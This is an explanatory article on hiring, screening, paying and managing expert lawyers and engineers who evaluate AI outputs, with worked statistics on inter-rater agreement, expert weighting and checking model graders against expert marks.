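A mechanical engineer could misjudge the foundation just as easily. Suppose a column puts 600 kilonewtons on a square footing 2 m wide, a pressure of 150 kilopascals (kPa), and the soil fails at 450 kPa. The factor of safety is 3, which is normal for a footing. But clay under load slowly loses water and shrinks. The pressure from the footing decreases with depth, to about 49 kPa in the middle of a 3 m layer of clay. If each kPa compresses the clay by 0.03% of its thickness, the footing sinks by 0.0003 × 49 × 3 = 0.044 m, or 44 mm, over several years. If the next column is 6 m away on firm ground, the floor between them tilts by 1 in 136. Geotechnical engineers commonly expect walls to crack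 at a tilt of about 1 in 300 and structural damage to begin at about 1 in 150.

Even the right specialist can be out of date. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7, the US standard for loads on buildings, raised the snow loads on its maps and lowered the factor engineers apply to them from 1.6 to 1.0. An engineer who combines the old map with the new factor designs the roof for a snow load that is 37.5% too low.

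It is sensible to require a licence of engineers who review foundations, but this is a poor requirement for those who review machine parts. Most US states exempt manufacturers' engineers from licensing, so it would exclude many people who design brackets for a living. Seniority is also a poor way to choose experts, since the most senior lawyers in JudgmentBench matched the intended order least often.

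### Screening with known answers

Developers can screen candidates most directly by giving them items whose answers are already known. Lawyers could review the memo that relies on *Casey* and another that correctly cites *Monroe*, which was partly overruled, on police officers. Engineers could review the same bracket under a steady load and under a reversing one. About half the items should be sound, or a candidate who objects to everything will pass. An invented case is a bad test item because it shows only whether the candidate looked it up.

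The test also has to be long enough. The table shows how often a candidate would pass at an 80% pass mark if all items are equally difficult.

| Candidate's usual accuracy | Passes a test of 10 items | Passes a test of 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A test of twenty items screens out nearly everyone who guesses, but about a quarter of the candidates who are right only 70% of the time still pass. The developer can catch more of them by mixing items with known answers into the real work. Nagl describes a similar practice in high-stakes examinations, where graders first calibrate on shared scripts and later receive hidden scripts with known scores, which show whether a grader has become stricter or more lenient.

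Two specialists should check the test's answer key, and candidates should be able to dispute it. The developer should also try the questions on current chatbots, because if a chatbot gets them all right, a candidate can pass by copying its answers. The test works only for questions with one right answer, so it can't identify who is a good judge of persuasiveness.

Mercor, a startup that recruits professionals for AI developers, interviews applicants with an AI system that adapts its questions to their field, and its staff then review the interview, according to Fortune (2026). The interview lasts 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research. A lawyer who can talk about search law in an interview may still not open the opinion when checking a citation, so a developer who hires through a labour supplier such as Mercor should still run its own test.

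Experts also need a way to decline an item. Yang and colleagues gave their lawyers a "Skip Task" button for work outside their field. On average, the lawyers skipped 12.7% of tasks about business deals and 4.8% of tasks about lawsuits. They most often skipped summarising a credit agreement for a securities filing, at 22.2%.

This suggests that the lawyers used the button for unfamiliar work, but probably not often enough. Nineteen of the 51 lawyers (37%) did not list transactions among their practice areas, including two who listed no areas. Many of them must have judged deal documents anyway. The developer should therefore assign items by specialty and keep the button for items sent to the wrong expert. It should also pay experts for the time they spend reading an item before declining it, so that they don't lose money by skipping.

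### What the hours cost

The JudgmentBench lawyers spent about 242 hours on 3,069 judgements, or just under five minutes per judgement. Yang and colleagues valued this time at $48,500, about $16 a judgement, but nobody actually paid that amount. They valued the time of eleven lawyers from two law firms at $1,000 an hour, though these lawyers worked pro bono. They valued the other 40 lawyers' time at $125 an hour. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited this second group and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour.

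The average combines two groups with very different hourly rates. The $48,500 total implies that the law-firm lawyers worked about 21 of the 242 hours, and those hours account for 43% of the value. A judgement would have cost about $10 if everyone's rate had been $125, and about $79 if it had been $1,000.

Five minutes is also too short to check citations. The lawyers were comparing the general quality of documents, and their instructions let them skim or search long attachments and told them to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgement. Twenty minutes is more realistic for a short memo with two or three citations that matter. A long brief could take hours, and if the developer sets the same limit for it, the experts will miss errors they were qualified to find.

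Suppose a developer wants three experts to judge each of 200 items, at 20 minutes a judgement. The judging takes 200 × 3 × 20 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours. The table adds work that developers tend to leave out of their budgets.

| Work | Hours | At $125 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging 200 items three times | 200 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Screening 15 candidates for two hours each | 30 | $3,750 | $30,000 |
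| Judging 20 hidden items with known answers three times | 20 | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Writing 200 items and their rubrics, three hours each | 600 | $75,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | 850 | $106,250 | $850,000 |

The three hours for writing come from *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark of 850 questions with about 12,500 criteria. Thirty-nine people who had passed China's legal qualification exam built it, and the team chose 17 of them as senior validators. At that rate, writing the items takes three times as long as judging them. A developer who already has real tasks and a rubric that fits them all can avoid most of that time.

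Models can also save expert time by doing part of the writing. Han and colleagues note that writing tasks by hand "scales with expert hours". For the 41 tasks they built with AI agents, engineers wrote only the brief and checked the result, while the agents built the project files and the grading program.

The number of experts matters as well as the number of hours. Five experts working ten hours a week each could finish the 200 hours of judging in four weeks. But if the items cover four specialties and each item needs three independent opinions, the developer needs at least twelve experts, some of whom will have little to do.

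### The market for expert labour

Companies that supply this kind of labour include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, according to Bloomberg Government's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Mercor is the easiest to study because it publishes its rates. Its page *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* lists $100 to $150 an hour for recent projects in corporate law, compliance, patents and trademarks, and $55 to $135 for general legal projects. Mercor rightly asks for lawyers who can tell critical legal errors from matters of style.

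The individual advertisements are less demanding. Mercor's *Lawyers* offers $90 to $150 for someone with at least four years of professional experience, and Mercor's *Experienced* offers $100 for a senior associate or above, for about ten hours a week. Of these three listings, only Mercor's *Attorney / Legal Expert (Real Estate / Energy)*, which offers $50 to $150, has a field of law in its title. According to Mercor's *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, the company keeps a permanent listing open for lawyers and recruits from it when a project starts at short notice.

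Other rates vary widely. An advertisement on the North Carolina Bar Association's job board offers pay by the task, estimated at $90 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared 11 platforms in early December 2026 and found that their median rates for law ran from $20 to $141. Part of the gap comes from hiring in different countries, and a developer who needs a practising American criminal lawyer is unlikely to find one for $20.

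Han and colleagues recruited practising civil, electrical and mechanical engineers through Mercor, but published rates for structural and mechanical engineers are scarce. PYMNTS reports rates of up to $120 an hour for software engineers, who do a different job. The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour on the AITraining.jobs rate card, and the site's *Geophysics Expert* lists a Mercor role at $80 to $90. About $100 an hour is a reasonable first guess for an engineering budget until a supplier gives a quote.

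The developer also pays the supplier's share. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from 2026, Mercor pays its experts more than $4 million a day, and its annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. Four million dollars a day is $1.46 billion a year, so clients pay roughly $1.37 for each dollar that reaches an expert. At that ratio, an hour that earns a lawyer $125 costs the developer about $171, and the 200 hours of judging cost about $34,000. The estimate is rough because the two figures may describe different months.

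Developers can't always find enough experts by paying more. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. Of the 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025, 80% were in the United States, so a developer who needs specialists in Polish procurement law or European building codes may do better to approach professional associations in Europe.

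The rates also affect who applies. Sara Kubik, an attorney with her own practice, told the Wall Street Journal that she does this work during slow months (republished in Mint as *Job seekers find a new source of income*). Lawyers who can bill clients $1,000 an hour have little financial reason to accept $125. The law-firm lawyers in JudgmentBench took part through their firms' pro bono programmes, which a commercial developer can't count on.

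### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

The most instructive errors experts know come from their clients' work, which they usually may not share. Possible signs of a breach include an oddly specific set of facts, a comment such as "we had this in a merger last year", or a client's name in a file's hidden properties. Removing names may not be enough, because the American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer discuss a client's case as a hypothetical only if the listener is unlikely to work out who the client is.

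The simplest precaution is to ban client files and build the items from public or invented documents. Yang and colleagues used hypothetical tasks with public documents and still screened everything for confidential and privileged information before releasing it. Han and colleagues' agents worked from published standards, public drawing sets and other licensable documents. Engineering carries another risk, because US export law can treat showing a controlled military drawing to a foreign reviewer as an export, even if the reviewer is in the United States.

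Monitoring experts' work can breach client confidentiality. Mint reports that Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. If such software records the screen of a laptop on which a lawyer also opens client files, the supplier may receive privileged material. Using a separate computer, or a workspace that runs entirely in the browser and records nothing outside itself, avoids this.

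A conflict of interest arises when an expert's other work gives them a reason to favour one answer. A lawyer might be suing the developer on behalf of a client, or an engineer might be marking a design based on their employer's product. Some experts also work for competing developers' suppliers. Kubik, for example, has worked for Mercor and two other AI-training companies. A conflict may not show in the marks, so the developer has to ask about it, and can use a short form covering the expert's employer, any current matter involving the developer, and other AI projects. Law-firm lawyers should also run the developer's name through their firm's conflict check. The interface should hide which model wrote each output and let the expert withdraw from any item.

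### Databases, standards and competing products

Experts need a subscription to look up a case like *Belton* in the best-known citators. Without one, they leave pincites unchecked or mark too many items "unsure". Some will use their firm's account, which may be licensed only for the firm's own work. Engineers have the same problem with standards such as ASCE 7, and may use an old edition they already own. The developer should buy access for the project, specify the edition in each item, and record which source the expert used.

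Paying for access to a database or standard doesn't necessarily give permission to train on what the experts find there. Subscription terms often restrict using the content to build a competing product. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's editorial summaries to train a rival research tool, and that this was not fair use. Ross appealed. A lawyer's own verdict that a case no longer supports a claim is much safer to use than a copied Westlaw summary, so experts should write their verdicts on the marking form in their own words and cite the publicly available court opinion they relied on. Before training begins, a lawyer for the developer should read the licence for every database and standard.

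The contract between the expert and the supplier can also leave rights unclear. Mint reports that Laura Kittel, an academic, read Mercor's contract as giving away royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. When she tried to change it, an AI assistant replied that it couldn't be amended. Mercor says the clause covers only material that workers choose to use in a project. Even on that reading, a lawyer who pastes in her firm's contract template may be granting rights that belong to the firm.

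### Liability for an opinion

When an engineer writes that a bracket is safe, somebody might build it. Engineers who worry about this write vague comments, choose "unsure" often, or refuse to approve anything. They may also mark more strictly than they would at work, which would teach a model to oversize its designs.

The contract should say that the verdict is for training and evaluation only, that nobody may rely on it for a real project, and that the developer will cover claims arising from its use. The form should ask whether the design meets the brief's stated requirements, not whether it is "safe", and no engineer should put a professional seal on the form. Experts should also check their insurance, because a policy for client work may not cover AI training. Even with this contract, customers may rely on the verdicts if the developer later advertises its model as "approved by licensed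 engineers".

### Experts who hand the work to a chatbot

Some experts let a chatbot do the judging. A Mercor spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI. The developer then pays expert rates for a model's opinion and mistakes it for a human one. If three experts consult the same chatbot, their agreement will look like strong evidence even though all three judgments came from one source.

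Mercor's time-tracking software is partly meant to prevent this, and the company asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the interview. Working time alone proves little. A quick answer can be honest, since the median choice in JudgmentBench took 1.92 minutes. One record lasted 3,244 minutes, presumably because a lawyer left the page open for two days.

A stronger test uses hidden items that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose there are eight such items, and an expert is flagged for giving the chatbot's wrong answer on at least six. If an honest expert would make each mistake 10% of the time, the chance of being flagged is about 1 in 43,000. But people may well make the same mistakes as chatbots. At 30%, the chance rises to about 1 in 89, and a developer with a few hundred honest experts would wrongly accuse several of them of using a chatbot.

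A suspicious result should therefore lead to a conversation in which the expert explains a few verdicts without help. False accusations can harm workers. Dagens PS reports a complaint from a worker who denies cheating and says a company closed their account with $3,000 unpaid.

The rules should also specify which tools experts may use. Westlaw and Lexis now include AI features, so banning all AI would rule out ordinary legal research. A workable rule lets experts use AI to find a source, but requires them to read it, reach the verdict themselves and cite the passage they based it on. They should also disclose any AI tools they used, because major AI companies' terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's critique could put the developer in breach of those terms without anyone noticing.

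## Measuring and resolving disagreement between experts

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It is misleading when most items pass. Suppose two engineers review the same 100 designs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90 designs, so raw agreement is 0.90, but when one engineer fails a design, the other fails it only half the time.

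Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each engineer passes 90% of the designs. If they gave out verdicts at random at that rate, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the designs and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that they actually achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

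A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The first row of the table gives this example, and the other rows show how much kappa can vary while raw agreement stays at 0.90.

| Both pass | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
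| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the last row, engineer B passes everything, perhaps without opening the files, and still agrees with A nine times out of ten. In the second row, kappa is almost the same as in the first, but here the cause is that A is stricter. A developer should therefore ask for the four counts as well as kappa.

The third row has as many disagreements as the first, but half the designs are bad, and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappas from two projects are therefore hard to compare unless similar shares of the items failed. Kappa is also imprecise when failures are rare, and the 0.44 has a margin of error of about ±0.33. Adding designs with known faults until about half the set should fail makes the estimate much more precise.

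The counts also give a rough estimate of how many faulty designs both engineers missed. Suppose all 15 designs that either engineer failed really are faulty. Each engineer caught half of the 10 faulty designs that the other caught. If they find faults independently, each has probably caught about half of all the faulty designs, which makes about 20 in total. About 5 of the 85 designs that both engineers passed would then be faulty. The true number is higher if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

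### Agreement on scores

Basic kappa treats scores of 70 and 72 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 70 and 20. A weighted kappa penalizes large differences more than small ones. The usual alternative is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the graders.

Suppose lawyer A gives three memos 50, 60 and 70 points, and lawyer B gives them 60, 70 and 80. They rank the memos in the same order and B always scores 10 points higher, so an ordinary correlation would be 1. But with a pass mark of 65, A fails the second memo and B passes it. The differences between the memos contribute a variance of 100 and the difference between the lawyers contributes 50, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 100 / (100 + 50) = 0.67. Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in severity and would give 1 here,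 so a report should state which version it used.

Averaging several graders' scores makes the result more reliable. If one grader's scores have reliability r, the average of k graders' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent.

### How far lawyers agree

In 1968, Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had 0.96. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result, since 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96. For the average of three graders, it gives 0.81.

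Newer figures for single graders are similar. Three reviewers who independently graded German case solutions reached an ICC of 0.63. In another German study, by Clemens Hufeld, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners, using a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of graders, so it overstates the disagreement between any two of them. By a rough calculation, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points, which is still a lot when 4 is a pass.

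A point scheme helps graders agree. In a third German mock exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. The two groups had different graders, which may explain some of the improvement.

These grades all cover a whole answer. When practising attorneys instead judged legal research answers on yes-or-no criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.64. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.63 for case solutions, because it measures agreement on one criterion at a time. A total over many criteria can be steadier, since some of the errors cancel out. Nagl also reports near-perfect agreement on binary criteria in a study outside law, though raters agree on binary answers partly because those answers record less detail.

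A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. Nagl lists a reliability of only 0.44 for the lawyers' rubric scores in JudgmentBench. One likely reason is that the documents earned similar marks, so there were few real differences for the lawyers to agree on. Kappa falls for the same reason when nearly every design passes.

High agreement can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may agree because they respond to the same surface features. According to Nagl, law grades rise with an answer's length, its use of legal jargon and the legibility of its handwriting. If all 17 professors preferred long essays, their average grades would still favor long essays.

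These figures may not hold for engineering. Once software has checked the geometry and stresses, engineers review the remaining assumptions, and they may agree less on those than on a complete design. A developer can measure their agreement by having two engineers review the same 60 designs, half of which have a known fault.

### Why experts disagree, and what to do about it

Kappa shows how much experts disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause.

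| Cause | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The expert changes the verdict after a second look | Recheck the item |
| Missing information | The experts worked from different documents | Supply the documents and ask again |
| A vague criterion | One criterion splits the experts on many items | Rewrite it and re-mark |
| Different severity | One expert is stricter on almost everything | Calibrate on shared examples |
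| A real dispute in the field | Both experts stand by their verdicts and give good reasons | Record both views |

It makes sense to try the remedies in this order because the first two take little effort and remove disagreements that would otherwise look like differences of opinion. An engineer who mistook a diameter for a radius will correct the error immediately. Two engineers who disagree about a roof may have used different editions of the snow-load standard, and two lawyers may disagree about a case because only one of them has a citator.

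A vague criterion such as "cites adequate authority" needs to be rewritten, because more training won't fix it. A clearer version would be "cites at least one decision that binds the court hearing the case".

The counts can show whether one grader is stricter than the other. In the first example, each engineer failed ten designs, so neither was stricter overall. If A had failed 15 and B 5, the developer could give both the same ten sample designs and have them discuss every difference before they continue grading. Adjusting the stricter grader's scores by the average difference is quicker, but it assumes that the two graders' average is right. It also doesn't work for disqualifying errors, such as citing a case that has been overruled on the point, because these are either present or absent.

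Some disputes remain after all this. Federal appeals courts, for example, disagree about how to apply the *Marks* rule on split Supreme Court decisions. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Hughes v. United States* (2018) but decided the case on other grounds. Engineers disagree about whether steel has a true fatigue limit, because some specimens have broken after hundreds of millions of load cycles at stresses once thought safe. The developer should record both views on such questions.

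To find the cause of a disagreement, the developer needs each expert's reason and the passage or calculation behind it. Experts should write these down before they see anyone else's verdict, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nagl reports that two graders work independently on NextGen, the new US bar exam, and that their differences go to adjudication. The developer should calculate kappa from the original verdicts, since experts who have talked to each other will agree more even if they are no more accurate.

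Finding out why experts disagree takes much less time than the original review. If two engineers each spend 20 minutes per design, reviewing 100 designs takes them 67 hours in total, and rechecking the ten they disagreed on takes less than seven.

### What a majority vote erases

A common shortcut is to collect three opinions and keep the majority's. This removes slips, but also well-reasoned minority views.

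In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same 15 answers to three exam questions. All three had the same official grading rules and model answers. Their overall agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders and for numerical scores. Agreement was 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34, worse than chance, on the third.

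That question was about a company director's authority and outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code is decisive in the model answer, but three answers reached the right result without citing it.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
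| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Under the grading rules, a correct answer gets 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The rules don't cover correct answers where the decisive section is missing. For the first answer, examiner A rated the reasoning "unusable" and the other two rated it "good". The average score of 5.3 falls in the band for "acceptable" reasoning, which none of them chose. A majority vote would record the reasoning as good and discard A's objection.

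On the other 12 answers, A's average was 5.5, compared with 6.3 and 6.1 for the other examiners, so A is not simply a strict marker. If the developer dropped A as an outlier, alpha would rise from 0.36 to 0.76 and the project would look much more reliable, but it would have lost the only examiner who insisted on the citation. Model graders wouldn't have replaced A's view, since 22 of the 26 tested scored in or near the majority's range and none consistently scored in A's.

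With only three contested answers and one dissenting examiner, the study is too small to show how common A's view is among Thai examiners. The 95% confidence interval for the alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The researchers deliberately skipped a calibration session because it would have removed the disagreement they wanted to study. With one, the examiners might have agreed on a rule for missing citations.

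A developer who trains models to write legal memos might well prefer A's rule, since readers can't check a memo that omits the decisive provision, even if its result is right. The developer should write its chosen rule into the rubric. It should also keep all three scores and the reasons for them, so that it can re-mark the answers if it later changes the rule.

### Weighting engineers by their track record

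Engineers often have to estimate a number that no solver can compute, such as the strength of a weld or the force of a robot's landing. In Roger Cooke's classical model, they first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Engineers who do well on these get more weight on the real question. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, civil aviation and the earthquake resistance of critical utility facilities among the method's uses.

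Suppose a laboratory has measured the fatigue strength of 20 welded brackets, and three engineers estimate each result without seeing it. Each engineer gives three figures per bracket: a low figure that the result has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an engineer's figures are well calibrated, about 1 of the 20 results should fall below the low figure, 9 between the low figure and the median, 9 between the median and the high figure, and 1 above the high figure.

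| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate (MPa) | 40, 60, 80 | 55, 60, 65 | 10, 60, 110 |
| Results below, in the lower half, in the upper half, above | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 1, 8, 10, 1 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0009 | 0.97 |
| Information | 0.70 | 1.92 | 0.02 |
| Calibration × information | 0.58 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Weight | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The formulas are in Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For calibration, the analyst calculates

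T = 2 Σ n ln(n/E),

where n is the number of results in each of the four intervals and E is the expected number (1, 9, 9 and 1). The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated engineer would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard chi-squared test. For A, T is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. B's ranges missed 9 of the 20 results when they should have missed about 2, so T is 16.4 and the score is close to zero.

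The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the engineer assigned to an interval and r is that interval's share of the question's full range. The full range covers everyone's figures and the true value, plus 10% at each end, which is 0 to 120 MPa here. A's four intervals take up 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 of it, which gives a score of 0.70. C is almost perfectly calibrated, but C's range of 10 to 110 MPa is so wide that it provides almost no information.

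An engineer whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst normally chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score. The example uses 0.05, and its final estimate is almost entirely A's. In practice, the most common version of the method put all the weight on a single expert in 12 of the 33 studies reviewed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

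The method averages the probabilities the engineers assign, not the ends of their ranges. Cooke and his co-authors explain why with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities gives weight to both experts' ranges.

### Does the weighting work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 studies when they were tested on the seed questions used to set them, and in 26 when they were set with 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. Cooke and colleagues later extended the second test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

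Performance weights beat equal weights because they gave narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they were more informative but slightly worse calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. The researchers compared the two by multiplying calibration by information, which is also how the method sets its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that this may automatically favour the method. Its criticism is of earlier tests, which also reused the seed questions. Testing on held-back questions avoids that reuse, but the possible bias from the score remains.

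Comparing single best estimates avoids this problem because it measures only their distance from the truth. The simple average of the experts' medians was 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted estimate, and 1.46 times as far as an estimate that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them instead of averaging the medians, which a developer can do without seed questions. Weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 11%.

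Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone, and found that the real differences were far larger. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate. An engineer's confidence in an estimate is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

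Critics have also objected that the calibration score isn't a "proper" scoring rule, so experts might score better by stating something other than what they believe. Colson and Cooke reply that the weights reward honesty as the number of questions grows, but the studies they reviewed used only 7 to 17 seed questions. The weights also depend on which questions the analyst picks, and they are themselves uncertain, a point that Bolger and Rowe made and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) repeats.

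Calleo objects that seed questions are often related. If one welder made all 20 brackets and had a bad week, every engineer would overestimate many of them for the same reason, but the test would count each miss as separate evidence. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 brackets provided only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, engineer B's calibration score would rise from 0.0009 to about 0.04.

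Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". It is worth the effort for a few numbers that affect many designs, such as the fatigue strength of a common weld. It needs numerical estimates, so it doesn't suit pass-or-fail verdicts, and it can't identify which failure mode an engineer should have considered.

### When one objection should be enough

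Suppose three engineers review the steel bracket with a peak stress of 100 MPa. Two assume a steady load and calculate a factor of safety of 2.5. The third points to a line in the brief that suggests the load reverses, and calculates 0.8. The average is 1.9 and the median is 2.5, so the design passes a minimum of 1.5 by either measure. But the bracket's real factor is 2.5 if the load is steady and 0.8 if it reverses, so the average is wrong in both cases.

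Adding more engineers wouldn't necessarily help. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme errors are so common among experts that averages may not stabilize as the panel grows. If most engineers overlook the same line in the brief, a larger panel will still approve the bracket, and with more confidence.

The developer should first find out whether the load reverses. If nobody can, the developer should use the most cautious credible view, here 0.8, because wrongly approving the design could cost far more than an unnecessary redesign. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the third engineer is right, a redesign costs $5,000, and a broken bracket would cause $1 million in damage. Approving the design then has an expected cost of $200,000. At these prices, redesign is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%.

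An objection has to be credible to fail a design, so the engineer should name the failure mode, point to the evidence and give a calculation that a colleague can repeat. A rule that let any objection fail a design would reject too many sound ones. The table assumes three engineers who each independently catch 70% of faulty designs and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty designs caught | Sound designs rejected |
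|---|---|---|
| At least two engineers object | 78% | 3% |
| At least one engineer objects | 97% | 27% |

The developer can keep most of the benefit of the second rule by rechecking the design after a single objection and failing it only if the recheck doesn't resolve the objection. This bracket's label should include the reason, such as "fails unless the load is confirmed as steady", so that nobody later mistakes it for a verdict on the bracket under every load.

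## Extending expert judgement with model graders

Experts who spend 20 minutes marking each output would need about 1,667 hours to mark 5,000, which would cost about $208,000 at $125 an hour. Most developers with that many outputs will want a model grader to mark the bulk of them. Before relying on one, they need to know where its verdicts differ from the experts'.

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs and have experts mark it against the rubric.
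2. Run the model grader on the same sample with the same rubric. The experts mustn't see its verdicts, and it mustn't see theirs.
3. Sort the disagreements by type of error and by severity.
4. Decide from the results which outputs the grader can mark alone, and let it mark them.
5. Keep sending a random share of those outputs to experts.

If the developer uses the sample to improve the grader's instructions, the final test needs a fresh sample. Nagl recommends drawing it from new tasks, because new answers to the same tasks don't show how the grader will do on other tasks. Where competent experts differ, the test should accept any verdict they consider defensible. In one study Nagl cites, graders selected using labels that forced raters to pick a single verdict performed up to 31% worse.

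Suppose experts mark 200 legal memos and fail 52 of them, each for one error. The grader wrongly passes 18 memos and wrongly fails 6.

| Error the experts found | Memos | Missed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent or mismatched case | 14 | 0 |
| Altered quotation | 12 | 2 |
| Misstated holding | 18 | 9 |
| Overruled decision | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 18 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 176 of the 200 memos (88%), with a kappa of 0.66. Many published graders do no better. But it misses 35% of the faulty memos, including almost all that rely on an overruled decision. The developer could use the grader to catch invented cases, use an ordinary program to compare quotations, run every citation through a citator and have lawyers check the holdings.

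A random sample contains few examples of rare errors. If 1% of memos rely on an overruled decision, a sample of 200 will contain two such memos on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The developer should therefore also test the grader on memos with serious errors planted in them. If the grader catches the errors in all 60 memos of a test set, it probably misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind.

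### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the grader marks all 5,000 memos and passes 80%. In the sample, it wrongly passed 9% of the memos and wrongly failed 3%, so its pass rate was 6 points too high. The corrected rate is 80 − 6 = 74%.

To find the margin of error, give each memo in the sample a 1 if the grader wrongly passed it, −1 if it wrongly failed it and 0 if it agreed with the experts. The average is 12/200 = 0.06, and the variance is 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error of the corrected rate combines the uncertainty from the sample with the much smaller uncertainty from the 5,000:

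√(0.1164/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/5,000) = 0.025.

The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±5 points. The 200 expert marks alone would also give 74%, with an interval of about ±6 points.

Experts would have to make about 113 more marks, or work 38 more hours, to narrow the interval this much without the grader. The benefit depends on the grader's accuracy. If it made half as many mistakes, the interval would shrink to ±3.5 points. If it disagreed with the experts on about 19% of the memos instead of 12%, adding its marks to theirs would not narrow the interval.

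Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It works even with a poor grader, but only if the 200 memos are a random sample of the 5,000. If the experts marked only memos that the grader was unsure about, they might find 40 wrongly passed and 10 wrongly failed. The correction would then be 15 points instead of 6, which is far too large. For the same reason, the calculation has to exclude the memos with planted errors.

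The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual marks. If the grader passed 160 of the 200 memos, about 11% of its passes are wrong, or around 450 of the 4,000 memos it passed in the full set. The corrected rate doesn't show which ones, and it doesn't account for errors the experts missed.

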